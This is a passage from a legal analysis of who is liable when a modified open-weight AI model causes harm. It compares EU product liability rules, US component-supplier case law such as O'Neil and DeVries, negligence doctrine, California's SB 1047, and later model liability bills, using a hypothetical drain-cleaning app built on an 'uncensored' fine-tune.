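A flaw that appears once in 10,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of showing up in 1,000 tests. An app that answers a million such questions a year would give about 100 dangerous answers, and the company is liable for those too. The development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) applies only if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance or small testing budget. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that keep this defence, including Germany and Hungary, while Finland's draft leaves it out.

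Liability can change which model a company picks, even though it cannot make the company find a flaw that its tests are unlikely to reveal. An anonymous merge becomes less attractive than a model from an identifiable lab, because the lab shares the liability if the model was defective from the start. Some companies will prefer a closed model whose developer promises by contract to cover claims. That reduces the use of open models, including safe ones, but it also reduces demand for fine-tunes of unknown origin, though this will not affect the first user, who wanted no customers.

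The pressure is weakest on companies with few assets. If a limited liability company with €20,000 in assets has an app that causes €500,000 of harm, the owners lose at most what they put in, and the customer goes largely unpaid. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. Compulsory cover would help the customer, and insurers could charge more for an app built on a model with no traceable history. It is uncertain whether they would offer affordable cover. The Commission must report by 9 December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance.

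## What component-supplier law in the United States would say about a base model

An American customer with the same injury would sue under state law, much of which comes from court decisions. Many of those decisions concern whether the supplier of a part or raw material is liable when someone else's finished product injures a person. A base model, meaning the lab's original before anyone modifies it, resembles such a part. If courts accept the comparison, the app company is liable as the maker of the finished product, and the lab usually is not. But model weights differ from physical parts and materials in ways that could change the result.

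### The rule in section 5

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises American case law in books called Restatements, which bind nobody until a court adopts them. Section 5 of its Restatement on products liability applies to a business that sells or otherwise distributes components. The business is liable for harm from a product containing its component if:

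- the component is defective in itself, and the defect causes the harm; or
- the business substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted this rule in a case about a metal press. Komatsu's presses had light curtains, infrared beams that stop the line when something breaks them. Another firm had designed the factory's production line with an unloading robot in the path of one beam, so the line could run only with that light curtain switched off. McArthur Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. A federal trial court rejected his claims against Komatsu, partly because the press itself was not defective. When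 asked whether state law contained the rule behind that decision, the Tennessee Supreme Court said that it did and that every court to face the question had accepted the rule.

The lab can compare itself with Komatsu, since it released a model with a working safeguard and somebody downstream turned the safeguard off.

Courts adopted the rule mainly because suppliers would otherwise have to examine products they had no part in designing. One federal appeals court warned that suppliers would need an expert in every customer's line of business. Another court thought the burdens, including harm to innovation, outweighed the benefit of giving injured people one more defendant with money. These reasons apply strongly to open models. Komatsu could have visited the factory, but Alibaba would have to track every derivative of Qwen.

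### Removable safeguards and substantial participation

The customer's lawyer could reply that the lab's model was defective from the start, because anyone can remove its safety training for a few dollars. Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that most American courts judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its benefits. The Restatement also requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, one that reduces the risk while keeping the benefits, but many courts have not adopted that requirement.

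Such an alternative is hard to find for the drain question. Keeping the weights closed would remove the reasons people download them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may make sense for pathogens, but a model that has never read about chlorine gas cannot warn anybody about it. The customer could argue that the lab could have made the safety training harder to remove. To win, the customer would need an expert to show that a suitable method existed when the lab released the model and would have withstood the first user's fine-tune.

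The lab could also be responsible for the app through substantial participation. Under the Restatement's commentary, a supplier substantially participates if it designs a component specifically for the finished product or plays a large part in deciding which component the product uses. Giving technical advice is not enough by itself, so publishing a guide to fine-tuning would not make the lab responsible. The lab might be responsible if it lent engineers to the company to choose and adapt the model.

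In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied this part of the rule to a language model. A mother had brought claims, including against Google, over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the Character.AI chatbot app. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports her allegations that Google invented and first built the underlying model and helped integrate its models into the app. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge's view that Google's alleged "considerable level of involvement" supported the claim. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) explains that Google could therefore be liable as the manufacturer of a component part.

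The ruling let the claim continue on the mother's allegations without deciding whether they were true. It concerned a close business relationship: Google licensed the technology, hired back key engineers and supplied computing services. The lab in the drain-cleaning chain, by contrast, has never heard of the app company. A lab that publishes its weights and also signs a partnership with an integrator would be in a weaker position because of what it did for that partner.

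### Valves, turbines and asbestos

In the "bare metal" cases, American courts dealt with companies that sold equipment that was safe as delivered, but to which the buyer then added something dangerous. The name comes from naval equipment that arrived without asbestos insulation.

Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs aboard the aircraft carrier *Oriskany* from 1965 to 1967, where he breathed asbestos dust, and developed a fatal cancer almost forty years later. His family sued Crane and Warren, which had supplied the ship's valves and pumps at least twenty years before he came aboard. The original asbestos seals inside them had long since been replaced, and other companies had made both the replacement seals and the insulation on the outside.

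In *O'Neil v. Crane Co* (2012), the California Supreme Court rejected the family's claims. It held that a manufacturer is liable for harm from another manufacturer's product only if its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or if it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use of the products. Crane and Warren were not liable merely because they could foresee that the Navy would use asbestos. Their designs did not require asbestos, since the Navy had specified it and the companies had made some valves and pumps without it.

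A Californian lab would rely heavily on this case, because its model works without the first user's fine-tune, which the lab neither made nor recommended. The comparison is imperfect, though, because none of the dust O'Neil breathed came from a part that Crane or Warren had made, whereas a fine-tuned model is still almost entirely the lab's work. The customer could argue that the merge's advice came from the lab's own product, slightly altered, and that the product therefore "contributed substantially to the harm". The lab would answer that the alteration removed the warning, and that nobody would have been hurt without the alteration. That answer is convincing for the drain question, but less so when the harm depends on a skill the lab trained into the model, such as finding flaws in software.

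The U.S. Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) reached the opposite result on similar facts. Two Navy veterans, Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries, developed cancer after working near turbines, pumps and blowers that needed asbestos to function. The manufacturers had delivered much of the equipment without asbestos, which the Navy added later. The Court chose the middle of three approaches from earlier decisions.

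| Approach | When the manufacturer must warn | Courts that have used it | Would the lab have to warn about the first user's fine-tune? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | It could foresee that people would use its product with the dangerous one | An Oregon appeals court, and the federal appeals court in the veterans' case | Probably |
| Required part | Its product requires the dangerous part | The U.S. Supreme Court for maritime cases, and the highest courts of New York and Maryland | Probably not |
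| Bare-metal defence | Only if it made, sold or installed the dangerous part | The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit | No |

The Court held, six to three, that a manufacturer has a duty to warn when its product requires a part to be incorporated, it knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

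A lab that releases a finished chat model does not meet the first condition, even if it knows people will fine-tune the weights, because the model is useful as it is. The argument that a lab meets the condition is stronger for a raw model, trained only to continue text, because most people must train it further before it can answer questions reliably. The Court also treats a part as required if the product would be useless without it or if the manufacturer directs its use. But although a raw model needs some further training, it does not need a fine-tune that removes warnings.

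Whether the lab meets the second condition depends on how specific its knowledge must be. Labs know that uncensored versions of popular models appear within days and that some will cause harm, but this lab did not know that a company would put one into an app about household chemicals. Holding the lab responsible for the general likelihood of harm would bring back the foreseeability rule, which the Court rejected because manufacturers would have to imagine and warn about every possible combination.

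On the third condition, a person who downloads a file labelled "uncensored" can be expected to understand the danger, but the app's customer cannot. The lab might argue that it expected the company to warn its own customers. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in dissent that the majority did not decide whether a manufacturer may rely on another business in this way.

Even if a court did impose the duty, a single sentence on the model page saying that further training can remove safety warnings might satisfy it. The app company, two uploads later, would be unlikely to see that sentence, and the customer would never see it.

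Sharkey, a law professor, reads the decision more broadly, to mean that a manufacturer can be liable for what others do with its product if it had reason to know they would do it. She suggests that the maker of an image generator may have to warn or build safeguards once it learns that people are fine-tuning the model on child sexual abuse material. There are good reasons to want such a duty, but the majority opinion is weak support for it, because an image generator does not require that kind of fine-tuning and the Court limited its rule to maritime law.

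Her argument from section 10 of the Restatement is better. That section can require a seller to warn about a substantial risk it discovers after the sale. But the duty also depends on whether the seller can identify and reach the people who need the warning, and a lab usually cannot do that once others have re-uploaded its weights.

### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

An idea from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) underlies these cases. He argued for placing liability on whoever can prevent an accident at the lowest cost, since that person will then find it worthwhile to prevent it. Lawyers call this person the cheapest cost avoider.

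Suppose the app's advice causes $50,000 of injuries a year. The company could prevent nearly all of them for $3,000 a year by checking answers about chemicals before customers see them. The lab could spend $2 million trying to make its safety training harder to remove, with uncertain results. On those figures, the company should bear the liability. If the lab had to share it, the company might take less care, because it would pay only part of the damages. Gorsuch made the same point about the makers of asbestos.

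Both sides in DeVries cited Calabresi's book, but they disagreed about who could avoid the harm at the lowest cost. The majority thought the turbine makers knew more about the finished equipment than the asbestos suppliers did, while Gorsuch thought the asbestos suppliers understood asbestos best. The same ambiguity affects AI, because a lawyer can compare the lab to either the turbine maker or the supplier of a part. Sharkey's example treats the image generator as the turbine and the fine-tuning as the asbestos. In the drain-cleaning chain, the app is the finished equipment and the model is a part, so the majority's reasoning suggests that the company behind the app is responsible.

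In the variant, there is no company between the attacker and the stranger. The attacker could avoid the harm simply by not attacking, but liability will not deter a person who expects never to be caught. The stranger could keep a backup, and the maker of the vulnerable program could fix it. The lab's surest precaution would be to keep the weights private, which would deprive every harmless user of the model. That would be excessive if it prevented only one wiped computer. For a model that could help someone cause mass deaths, it might well be the least burdensome precaution available, and only the lab could take it.

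*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), in the *Journal of Tort Law*, draws on component-supplier law to suggest factors for courts to consider when several people contribute to an AI system. In the drain-cleaning chain, those factors mostly point to the company as the responsible party.

| Factor | The lab | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Relative expertise | Knows how it trained the model | Knows what its customers ask |
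| Where precautions are most efficient | Can add safeguards that others may remove | Can check the final answers |
| Context of deployment | Released a general model | Offers advice about household chemicals |
| Foreseeability of specific uses and risks | Could foresee modification in general | Could foresee this very question |
| Participation in the harmful outcome | Supplied the original weights | Chose the merge and sold the app |

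There is no set rule for weighing the factors when they conflict. A lab may have far more expertise about a dangerous capability than the small firm that deploys the model, while the firm participates more directly in the harm. Two courts could weigh those facts differently, and Gorsuch objected to the majority's test in DeVries partly because such standards are hard to predict. In a related study that Mozilla (2025) commissioned, Beatriz Botero Arcila proposes fault as the starting point for liability. Anyone in the chain could share responsibility if the claimant proved carelessness. Claimants would have easier access to evidence and a lighter burden of proof, and some cases would justify stricter liability.

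### Lawsuits over less than $100 of Teflon

The history of medical implants suggests how liability can affect a supplier that earns almost nothing from a risky use. Vitek made jaw implants with DuPont's Teflon. Many broke into fragments and caused severe pain. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and the patients' lawyers then sought damages from DuPont.

According to the House Judiciary Committee's report on the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998), DuPont faced 651 lawsuits in 41 states over ten years because of less than $100 worth of Teflon. The company defended them successfully, but doing so cost several million dollars. Medmarc's *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act*, an insurer's account, puts the cost much higher, at $8 million a year for five years, or about $61,000 per suit.

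DuPont had little reason to keep taking that risk. *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Regulation and Government Information* (Benson, 1994) reports that DuPont sold about $600,000 of three materials for permanent implants, or about 0.006% of those materials' total market of $10.5 billion. In March 1993 Dow Corning stopped supplying silicone for permanent implants, and DuPont withdrew its three materials from that market on 31 January 1994. Dow Chemical had also nearly stopped supplying implant makers. The House committee found no case in which a final judgment held one of these suppliers liable. A draft of the White House's *Statement of the President* (1998) attributes the withdrawals to fear of defence costs.

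Congress responded with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, which makes a supplier liable for harm from an implant only if the supplier is also the implant's manufacturer or seller, or if its material did not meet the contract or specifications. Courts must decide quickly whether to release the supplier from the case. The House committee also provided for bringing a supplier back into the case after a judgment against the implant maker if the evidence showed that the supplier had been negligent.

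The evidence for a shortage is weaker than the evidence that suppliers left. Benson represented the manufacturers' trade association, which had commissioned the market study behind his figures. Committee members who opposed the bill found that a 1997 register listed several makers for almost every implant said to be at risk. Some of those makers may still have been using stockpiled material, since Benson had said that some manufacturers held about three years' supply from DuPont, which would have lasted until about then. The opponents also pointed out that implant makers could promise to cover their suppliers' legal costs, though Benson had said such promises were too expensive for small companies.

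Labs that publish weights have even less direct revenue to set against legal costs than DuPont did, because they earn nothing from a download. DuPont could refuse to sell to implant makers and keep the rest of its market, but a lab cannot publish weights for everyone except the people who make risky apps. In practice it can only choose whether to publish at all, so many lawsuits over one use could end the supply for every other use. However, some labs publish models to win customers for paid services, and they might accept legal costs that DuPont would not have accepted for $600,000 of sales. No lab has yet had to decide whether to keep publishing while facing hundreds of suits.

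The 1998 Act applies only to implants, but its method could suit open models. The committee's version required a supplier to meet any specifications it had published itself, among others. An equivalent rule would release a lab from a lawsuit early if its model page was accurate, but keep it in the case if the page overstated how well the safeguards had performed in tests.

### Defendants who cannot pay

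In both the asbestos and implant cases, people sued upstream partly because the businesses closer to the danger had gone bankrupt. Having few assets also weakens a company's incentive to take care, in the United States as in Europe, and a simple inequality shows by how much. Suppose a precaution costs B, lowers the probability of an accident by ΔP, and the accident would cause a loss of L. A company that must pay for the whole loss will take the precaution if

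B < ΔP × L.

If its assets, A, are smaller than L, it can lose no more than A, and it will take the precaution only if

B < ΔP × A.

If checking the app's answers costs $1,000 a year and lowers the chance of a $500,000 injury from 2% to 1%, the check prevents $5,000 of expected harm and is worth buying. But a company with $20,000 in assets avoids only $200 of expected loss, so it has no financial reason to buy the check.

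Holding the lab liable would give the customer somebody to collect from. Sharkey quotes a California decision that accepts this as one reason to hold component suppliers liable, since a supplier may be the only member of the enterprise the injured person can reach. Gorsuch called the result a "social insurance policy" in which everyone pays for other people's mistakes. The House committee took the same view in 1998, insisting that an implant maker's bankruptcy created no new duty for its suppliers.

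Gorsuch's objection is usually the stronger one for open weights. A supplier who deals with its customers can ask for proof of insurance before shipping, but a lab cannot check the finances of people who download its weights. Making the lab liable when those people are insolvent would force it to pay without giving it any way to choose safer users. Requiring integrators to carry insurance would address the problem more directly.

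The 1998 Act has an exception worth copying, which lets a court hold a supplier liable if the same owner controls both the supplier and an implant maker that lacks the money to pay. Without a similar rule for AI, a lab could put a risky app into a subsidiary with almost no assets and describe itself as only a component supplier.

### Whether free weights count as commercial distribution

Section 5 covers only those "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing" components. A lab that gives its model away may still be covered, because the Restatement elsewhere counts giving a product away to promote another commercial activity as distribution. The result would probably resemble the EU's, with section 5 covering a company such as Alibaba if its free models bring customers to its paid services, and a university having a better argument that it isn't covered.

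The two users are almost certainly outside the rule. In O'Neil, the California Supreme Court discussed an earlier case in which a guest fell in a hotel bathtub. The hotel was not strictly liable for the tub's design because it was not in the business of making or selling tubs, and it had no continuing relationship with the manufacturer through which it could demand a safer product or share the cost of insurance. A hobbyist who downloads a model has no such relationship with the lab.

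Strict liability also requires a product, and American courts have traditionally looked for something tangible. Sharkey would replace that test with one based on whether the thing exposes society to grave and widespread harm. The component claim in Garcia could proceed only on the basis that a chatbot app can be a product, but a finished app is easier to classify as a product than a bare file of weights.

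### Negligence as the way around a missing seller

A negligence claim does not require a product or a sale. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm as a result. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for lawsuits over foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build. He prefers it to strict liability partly because it takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people.

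This argument is especially relevant to open weights. A lab that gives a model away receives only a small part of the value that others get from it. Under strict liability for all resulting harm, it would pay for the damage while its users kept most of the gains, and it might stop publishing a model that did much more good than harm. In a negligence case, a court can count those gains when it decides whether publication was reasonable. American judges often express the test for a precaution as

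B < P × L,

where P is the probability of harm without the precaution. If the lab could have found a serious danger with a $5,000 test and skipped it, the inequality favours the claimant. If the only effective precaution was to withhold the model, B includes everything that its users would have lost.

The people who modified the weights could also be liable for negligence. The first user might defend the fine-tune by pointing to its honest "uncensored" label. The second user merged it into a model for household advice, and if the page did not mention the missing safety training, a jury could easily find that careless. Neither has to be a business to be liable for negligence, though they would be no easier to find or collect from.

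Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow claims for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing, and to let a case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions. The second change would help plaintiffs suing a closed developer that controls the whole system. It would help less in the drain-cleaning chain, because two other people had changed the lab's weights, so a malfunction in the merged model is poor evidence that the lab was careless.

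Ramakrishnan also acknowledges that the prospect of lawsuits may discourage a lab from investigating its model's dangers, because doing so creates documents that claimants can use in court. No liability rule removes this problem. Sharkey expects liability to encourage testing instead, since drug manufacturers keep testing their products after sale partly because patients can sue. But drug manufacturers must also submit trial data to a regulator and update their labels, which makes it harder for them to stay ignorant of the risks. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before release, with public bodies or neutral experts checking that labs investigate the risks. Open weights reduce the problem somewhat, because outsiders can test the model even if the lab chooses not to.

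### A stranger's crime

In the variant, the lab would argue that its responsibility ended when the attacker decided to break into a computer. But under American negligence law, a crime usually does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a burglar's crime does not excuse a hotel that left guests' room keys on an unattended desk.

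The stranger would therefore have to show that the lab was careless to publish the model at all, given the risk of such attacks. That is easier if the lab's own tests showed that the model could break into computers and that a cheap fine-tune removed its refusals. In that case, the lab created the dangerous skill and the first user only made it available, so the harm is more closely connected to the lab's work than in the case of the missing chlorine warning.

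Proving that the model made a difference may be harder. The lab would argue that the attacker could have used another model or an ordinary hacking tool, and it could cite the British cybersecurity agency's finding that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses. The stranger needs evidence that this attack would probably have failed, or never been tried, without the lab's weights. Such evidence may exist if the attacker had no technical skill and relied on the model for the whole attack. The type of loss matters too. American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and they disagree about whether deleted files count as damaged property.

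### What an "as is" licence can do

The "as is" disclaimer in most open licences can bind people who accept the licence, here the two users and the company. If the company pays the customer and then tries to recover the money from the lab, the disclaimer may defeat the company's claim.

The stranger with the wiped computer accepted no licence. California extended strict liability to bystanders in 1969, and a bystander's claim does not depend on a contract with the manufacturer. The app's customer at most agreed to the company's terms, and under the Restatement a seller's disclaimer does not bar an otherwise valid product claim for injury to a person. The licence therefore has little effect on whether injured people can sue the lab, but it has a good deal of effect on which businesses and users in the chain bear the loss.

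No American court appears to have ruled on whether the developer of open weights is liable for harm caused by a version that someone else modified. The early lawsuits Ramakrishnan cites include several against Character Technologies and OpenAI over chatbots that the companies ran themselves and could change or withdraw for every user at once.

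## Holding the original developer responsible: SB 1047 and the 2026 model bill

American courts have not yet decided who is responsible for what people do with an open-weight model, and several bills would hold the original developer responsible. The developer is usually the easiest party to find, often has the most money, and can act before the weights are public. In 2024, both houses of the California legislature passed such a bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it.

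### Which copies SB 1047 covered

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis from June of that year, sets out four kinds of "covered model derivative":

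- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy that someone has changed by means other than fine-tuning;
- a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP;
- a copy that someone has combined with other software.

The original developer was responsible for all four. A larger fine-tune created a new covered model, and whoever made it became the developer. A later amendment also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $42 million, so this condition would have mattered only once computing became about four times cheaper.

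Under SB 1047, the first user's fine-tune, the merge and the copy inside the app in the drain-cleaning chain would all have been derivatives of the lab's model, if that model had been large enough. The bill's threshold for making modifiers responsible was close to the EU's, which is one third of the original model's compute. Below that threshold, EU law usually gives nobody duties for the modification, but SB 1047 left them with the lab.

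The bill would still not have helped either injured person. Neither injury was a critical harm, and a model the size of Qwen3.8-27B would have to be trained on about 600 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. The state's attorney general would have enforced the bill and could have sought damages for people harmed.

### Shutdown duties and release duties

SB 1047 required a developer to be able to shut its model down. Open-source developers feared this would mean a hidden kill switch in every download, or liability for copies they could not reach. The June amendments limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer" and let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware instead of the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch.

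The amendments did not limit the duties at release in the same way. Before publishing, the lab had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. It could not publish if there was an unreasonable risk that either could cause or enable such harm. Although a lab would not have had to switch off a stranger's copy, it could have broken the law by publishing a model that a stranger could easily make dangerous.

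The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of every fine-tune below the threshold. It cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or about 200,000 tokens. A third of 13 trillion tokens is more than 20 million times that amount. The committee responded by letting a new state body adjust the thresholds from 2027. Lowering the fine-tuning threshold would have relieved the lab of some responsibility, but passed it to modifiers with far less money.

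In August the legislature replaced the "reasonable assurance" requirement with reasonable care, the standard used in negligence law. The change helped open-weight developers more than the shutdown amendment did. A lab that had tested how easily others could remove its safeguards, and had acted on the results, could now defend its decision to publish the model even if someone later misused it.

### The open-source dispute and the veto

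The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, and that developers could not foresee or block every use of a model. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that developers would hold back their models if they were held responsible for what others did with them, and that universities relying on those models would suffer.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, and its sponsors replied that it covered only the most expensive models and imposed duties on almost nobody who fine-tuned one. They also pointed out that injured people could already sue a careless developer.

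The sponsors were right that hobbyists had little to fear from the attorney general. But this did not answer Li's concern, because a university loses access to a model if the lab decides not to publish it, even if the university has no duties. The Chamber's alternative was also weak, because few users could pay for $500 million of damage, and a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a user who intends harm.

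Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether people used a model in a high-risk setting. He also thought it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not address derivatives in his veto message, so the open-source dispute remained unresolved. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it still protects whistleblowers. It drops the shutdown requirement, the duty of care over derivatives and the liability for harm.

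### The exception for substantial alterations

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a model bill for state legislatures. Unlike SB 1047, it would let injured people sue. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis) declares frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers, which would settle two questions American courts have left open.

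The compute threshold is again 10^26 FLOP, but the term "frontier AI developer" also covers anyone who develops, maintains or controls a general model that could cause death or serious injury if it ran without meaningful human control. Many models far smaller than those covered by SB 1047 could meet that description, probably including the lab's.

A developer stops being the manufacturer if somebody else has substantially altered the model. Under Section 3(8), the alteration must meet two conditions:

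- it materially changes the model's capabilities, behavior or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen when it released or last updated the model;
- it is the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to attach liability to it.

The same section excludes routine fine-tuning and any change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Under Section 5(c), the developer must prove on the balance of probabilities that the exception applies.

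In the drain-cleaning chain, the lab can probably prove that the first user's fine-tune changed the model's behavior and that the change led to the injury. But it cannot plausibly claim that the change was unforeseeable, because uncensored versions of popular models are common. Even if this particular fine-tune had been unusual, the lab should have known that publishing the weights would let someone make it. The same reasoning applies to the merge, so the lab remains the manufacturer.

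It is hard to think of a change to published weights that would qualify. A lab might succeed if researchers later invented a technique that gave an old model a dangerous new skill, and nobody could have foreseen this at release. But foreseeability is judged at the last update, so a lab that kept correcting its model after learning of the technique would lose an argument that might still work for a lab that had abandoned its model.

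The exception suits closed models better. If a thief steals a company's weights and strips out the safety training, the company has not released anything that enabled the change. It can argue that the theft was unforeseeable, although its security precautions would come under scrutiny.

### What would make an altered model defective

To hold the lab liable as the manufacturer, the customer must still prove that the model was defective. Under the common-law rules for component suppliers, the lab could argue in its defence that its own version gave the warning. Section 7 of the bill weakens that defence by directing courts to consider whether the safeguards were "reasonably robust" against removal through fine-tuning, and whether the lab tested for such removal before publishing the weights.

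If a lab ran those tests, found that the safeguards could be removed for a few dollars and published the model anyway, the results would be strong evidence against it. Skipping the tests would not put the lab in a better position, because a court can treat missing tests as a sign of a defect and draw adverse conclusions from missing records. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage labs from investigating their own models.

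Courts would also consider whether the developer monitored use, limited the rate of requests and could withdraw the model, but open-weight developers do not have this degree of control. The developer must also keep records such as logs of the model's behaviour for six years, yet a lab receives no logs from copies running on other people's computers. A sensible court would not penalise the lab for lacking records it could never have had. It might still conclude that publishing a dangerous model without any means of monitoring it was the defect.

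The bill's justification is also weaker for open weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) argues that frontier developers have exclusive control over design choices and are best placed to prevent harm. That is true of the original training, but after publication anyone can examine and change the weights, and the app company has better control than the developer over what its customers see.

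The bill applies to all harm that occurs after it takes effect, regardless of when the developer released the model. This would be especially harsh on developers of existing open models because they can do little about copies already in circulation, while a company can improve or withdraw an old closed model.

### Several manufacturers and one bill to pay

Under section 5(d), when more than one frontier developer has worked on a model, each is a manufacturer, including the developer of the base model and any developer that released weights "enabling the deployment that caused the harm". If a second lab heavily retrained the first lab's model and published its own version, both would be manufacturers, and the first would remain one even though the second had worked on the model more recently. The bill does not specify how this rule fits with the exception for substantial alterations, which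 could matter if the second lab's changes were unforeseeable.

Section 6 then makes everyone in the chain whose conduct was a proximate cause jointly and severally liable. The customer can collect the full amount from any one of them, who can then seek contributions from the others. Suppose the damages are $500,000, and a court assigns 80% of the responsibility to the app company and 20% to the lab, but the app company has only $20,000. If each paid only its own share, the customer would receive $120,000. Under joint and several liability, the lab pays the remaining $480,000. It can claim $380,000 of that from the app company, but the company has no money left to pay it.

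The wording is not entirely clear, because it makes each person liable "to the extent" that their conduct caused the harm. A defendant could argue that this limits their liability to their own share. But that reading would make the rest of the section, on contributions between defendants, largely unnecessary.

The bill also covers the two users, because its definition of "deployer" includes anyone who makes a frontier model available to others, even if they are not acting as a business. Both users could therefore be liable if their uploads were a proximate cause of the harm. This closes the gap that the commercial-activity condition leaves in EU law, but in practice the customer would pursue the lab, which is easier to find and collect from.

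A developer could not use its licence to pass these costs on. The bill voids any clause that requires others in the chain to cover the developer's liability. It also voids clauses that waive or limit claims under the Act, so the "as is" disclaimer would no longer protect the lab against a claim from the app company. A closed developer could still promise to cover its customers' losses in return for a higher price, but an open-weight lab has no such price to raise.

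The stranger with the wiped computer would have a more promising claim than under most of the laws described so far. The attacker counts as a deployer, and the lab counts as a manufacturer and has money to pay damages. The stranger must still prove that the model was defective and that it made the attack possible, and whether deleted files count as property would depend on state law. If the claim succeeds, the lab could have to pay for a crime committed by someone it has never dealt with.

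### Strict liability for catastrophes

The institute published a second model bill for much larger harms. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) classes the development and release of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that American law has long used for work such as blasting with explosives. The claimant would not have to prove a defect or carelessness. The harm must involve at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

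Under this bill, a developer that releases weights is liable for five years after release for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model or any model derived from it. Deployers, integrators and hosts are exempt unless they are frontier developers of the model or belong to the same group. The bill covers far fewer developers than its companion because meeting the compute threshold is mandatory, not just one way to qualify.

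The five-year limit may help open-weight developers. The general rule makes a frontier developer liable for all catastrophic harm from its models, foreseeable or not, with no end date. If the provision on open weights replaces the general rule, a developer faces less liability for publishing a model than for keeping it closed. Tsalidis probably intended this reading, since the provision would have almost no effect if it only added to the general rule.

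Neither the customer nor the stranger could sue under this bill. It suits a case in which someone uses an altered frontier model to help shut down a regional power grid. Such a case need not involve an integrator, and the lab may be the only party that could have prevented the harm.

### How the AI LEAD Act treats modifiers

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced in September 2025 by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, covers any AI system, with no compute threshold. A deployer who makes a "substantial modification" is liable as a developer. The original developer avoids strict liability only if that modification was the sole cause of the harm.

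The change must alter the system's purpose, function, design or use, and the developer must have neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Standard open licences authorise every modification, so the first user's fine-tune would probably not qualify. If the lab had used a licence that prohibited removing the safety training, it would still have anticipated that somebody would remove it. The lab again loses its exception, for nearly the same reason as under the model bill.

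The first user might also be liable as a developer, in which case a claimant would not have to prove a substantial modification. The bill's definition of a developer includes someone who designs a system, and it counts fine-tuning as part of design. The attacker in the variant would be liable too, for intentionally misusing the system contrary to its intended purpose.

| Question | SB 1047, final version | Model product liability bill | AI LEAD Act |
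|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Above 10^26 FLOP, or capable of serious harm | Any AI system |
| When does a modifier take over? | Fine-tuning of at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP that costs more than $10 million | An unforeseeable change causes the harm | An unauthorised, unanticipated change is the sole cause |
| Who answers for the first user's fine-tune? | The lab, if the model is large enough | The lab, and perhaps the first user | The lab, and perhaps the first user |
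| Who pays if the lab is out of reach? | No substitute | Others in the chain who contributed to the harm | The deployer |

The AI LEAD Act's most useful idea for open weights is in the last row. If the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account, the deployer is liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. If the developer can be sued and can pay, the court must dismiss a deployer that has done nothing wrong itself. An app company would have a financial reason to choose a model from a lab that can be sued in American courts over an anonymously released merge of other models.

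Before making a system available in the United States, foreign developers would also have to appoint an agent there to receive legal papers. This would make it easier to sue a Chinese lab, but it would not give the customer any assets to collect from. BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* shows the bill going to committee on the day it was introduced and lists no later step.

### The Senate push in autumn 2026

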